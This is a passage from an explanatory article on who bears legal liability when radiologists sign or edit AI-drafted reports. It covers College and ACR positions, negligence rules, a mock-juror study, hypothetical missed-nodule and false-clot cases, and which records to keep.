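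The College is concerned about products that gain new functions. It gives the example of software that transcribes a consultation, which may need no MHRA approval until the vendor adds summaries written by generative AI. Hospitals and doctors could then face legal challenge for using a product that no longer complies. The same problem could arise if an update lets a reporting tool analyse the images as well as the dictated text, so departments need to know what an update adds before they install it.

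The College asks for a national deliberation on liability, led by the commission. The proposals it lists for discussion include joint liability for the manufacturer and the hospital, joint liability for the manufacturer and the government, and sole liability for the manufacturer when AI works autonomously. It also wants the deliberation to consider whether a doctor could one day be negligent for not using AI. The proposals have not changed who is liable now.

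### Who answers for a signed report

The College describes case law on healthcare AI failures as limited, so lawyers have to apply older rules. In a typical negligence claim, the patient must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused harm. A hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failings, such as installing software it never tested. A manufacturer may be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning. More than one party can be liable for the same injury, and the details vary between countries and between American states.

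The radiologist who signs the report is the easiest responsible party to identify. The American College of Radiology holds that practices and their physicians "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care they provide. This reflects the usual position of a doctor who signs a report, but a professional society cannot release a manufacturer from liability, and courts might not adopt its standards. The parameter cites a 2013 case in which the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat another College standard as a national rule on who may perform a procedure. The Arizona opinion mentioned earlier, which found such standards useful, was a concurrence.

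Manufacturers of assistive software emphasise that a radiologist approves every report. If a patient sues over an error, they could argue that the radiologist had the last chance to correct it. The patient's lawyer could reply that people predictably over-rely on fluent drafts. Aidoc's announcement lists automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting, so a company in its position would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. Whether over-reliance makes a product defective would depend on the product's design, its warnings and the available alternatives.

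Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI can affect how people judge a radiologist who misses an abnormality. Bernstein and colleagues, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), gave American adults a hypothetical lawsuit over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether it had found the abnormality. Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found what the radiologist missed than when both had missed it. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them less likely to blame the radiologist for overruling it.

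The experiment used short written cases about software that detects abnormalities. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the images and deliberate together, so the results are better evidence about first impressions than about verdicts. They also do not show what jurors would think of a radiologist who signed an AI-drafted report containing an invented finding.

### The radiologist deletes a correct finding

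In the earlier example, a radiologist deleted the 7 mm nodule from the woman's CT report because it looked like a blood vessel seen end-on. Suppose instead that the draft was right. A year later, another scan shows that the nodule has grown, and a biopsy finds cancer.

The original draft would be powerful evidence for the patient because it shows that the software detected the nodule and that the radiologist was told about it. But the legal question is whether a competent radiologist could reasonably have taken the nodule for a vessel, and an expert would judge that from the images. A note made at the time, such as "continuous with a vessel on adjacent slices", would support the radiologist more than an explanation written after the diagnosis, but it could hurt the defence if the images plainly contradict it.

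The software's error rate also matters when judging a radiologist who deleted a correct flag. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans contain an important nodule, and the detector flags 90 of them but also flags 90 of the other 900 scans. Half of its flags are then false, and a radiologist who deleted none of them would send 90 patients for unnecessary follow-up. In court, everyone knows that the deleted flag was correct, so the decision to delete it looks worse than it may have seemed at the time.

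The patient would also have to show that the deletion made a difference. If the practice's rule was to rescan a nodule of this size after six months, a correct report would probably have led to a diagnosis about six months earlier, not a full year earlier. Experts would have to assess whether the six-month delay changed her treatment or her chances of survival.

### The radiologist signs a false finding

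Suppose the draft for another patient describes a nonexistent clot in a lung artery. The radiologist signs the draft, the emergency doctor prescribes a blood thinner, and the patient has a serious bleed. A second radiologist reviews the scan and finds no clot.

The radiologist's position is difficult because, by signing the report, they adopted a statement that the images contradict. Saying that software wrote the sentence would explain the mistake but probably not excuse it. The defence would be stronger if an artefact, such as blurring from the patient's breathing, looked enough like a clot to mislead a careful reader.

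The hospital's responsibility depends partly on how it used the software. If it set a reporting target that left radiologists only seconds to review each draft, or ignored an audit showing that drafts repeatedly reported clots that were not there, the patient could argue that the hospital's own decisions contributed to the harm. The same applies if it used the software on patients it was not intended for, such as children when the instructions specify adults.

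The manufacturer would come under scrutiny if an update had increased the number of falsely reported clots and the manufacturer had not warned customers. The American College of Radiology wants manufacturers to notify practices before deploying a new version.

| Record | Deleted correct finding | Signed false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft and signed report | Shows that the software reported the nodule | Shows whether the software or the radiologist introduced the clot |
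| Edit log with times and reasons | Shows when and why the radiologist deleted it | Shows whether the radiologist changed the sentence |
| Images and viewing log | Let experts judge whether it resembled a vessel | Let experts judge whether it resembled a clot, and show how long the scan was open |
| Software version and release notes | Link the flag to that version's false-alarm rate | Link the error to an update |
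| Acceptance tests and audits | Show how far the department had reason to trust such flags | Show whether the hospital knew of the problem |
| Instructions for use and training records | Show what the radiologist knew about the software's limits | Show whether the hospital used it as intended |
| Messages to the treating doctor | Show whether anyone mentioned the nodule | Show when the doctor learned of the correction |

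Even a long viewing time does not prove a careful reading, since five minutes on screen could include a telephone call.

Keeping rejected drafts exposes radiologists to legal risk because each draft could become evidence that they overruled a correct finding. But deleting the drafts would also remove the evidence that radiologists were usually right to overrule them, and a draft that disappears after a complaint will look suspicious. The College's advice against permanently storing unused AI output still allows a fixed retention period. A hospital can set that period in advance with its lawyers and suspend deletion as soon as it learns of a possible claim.
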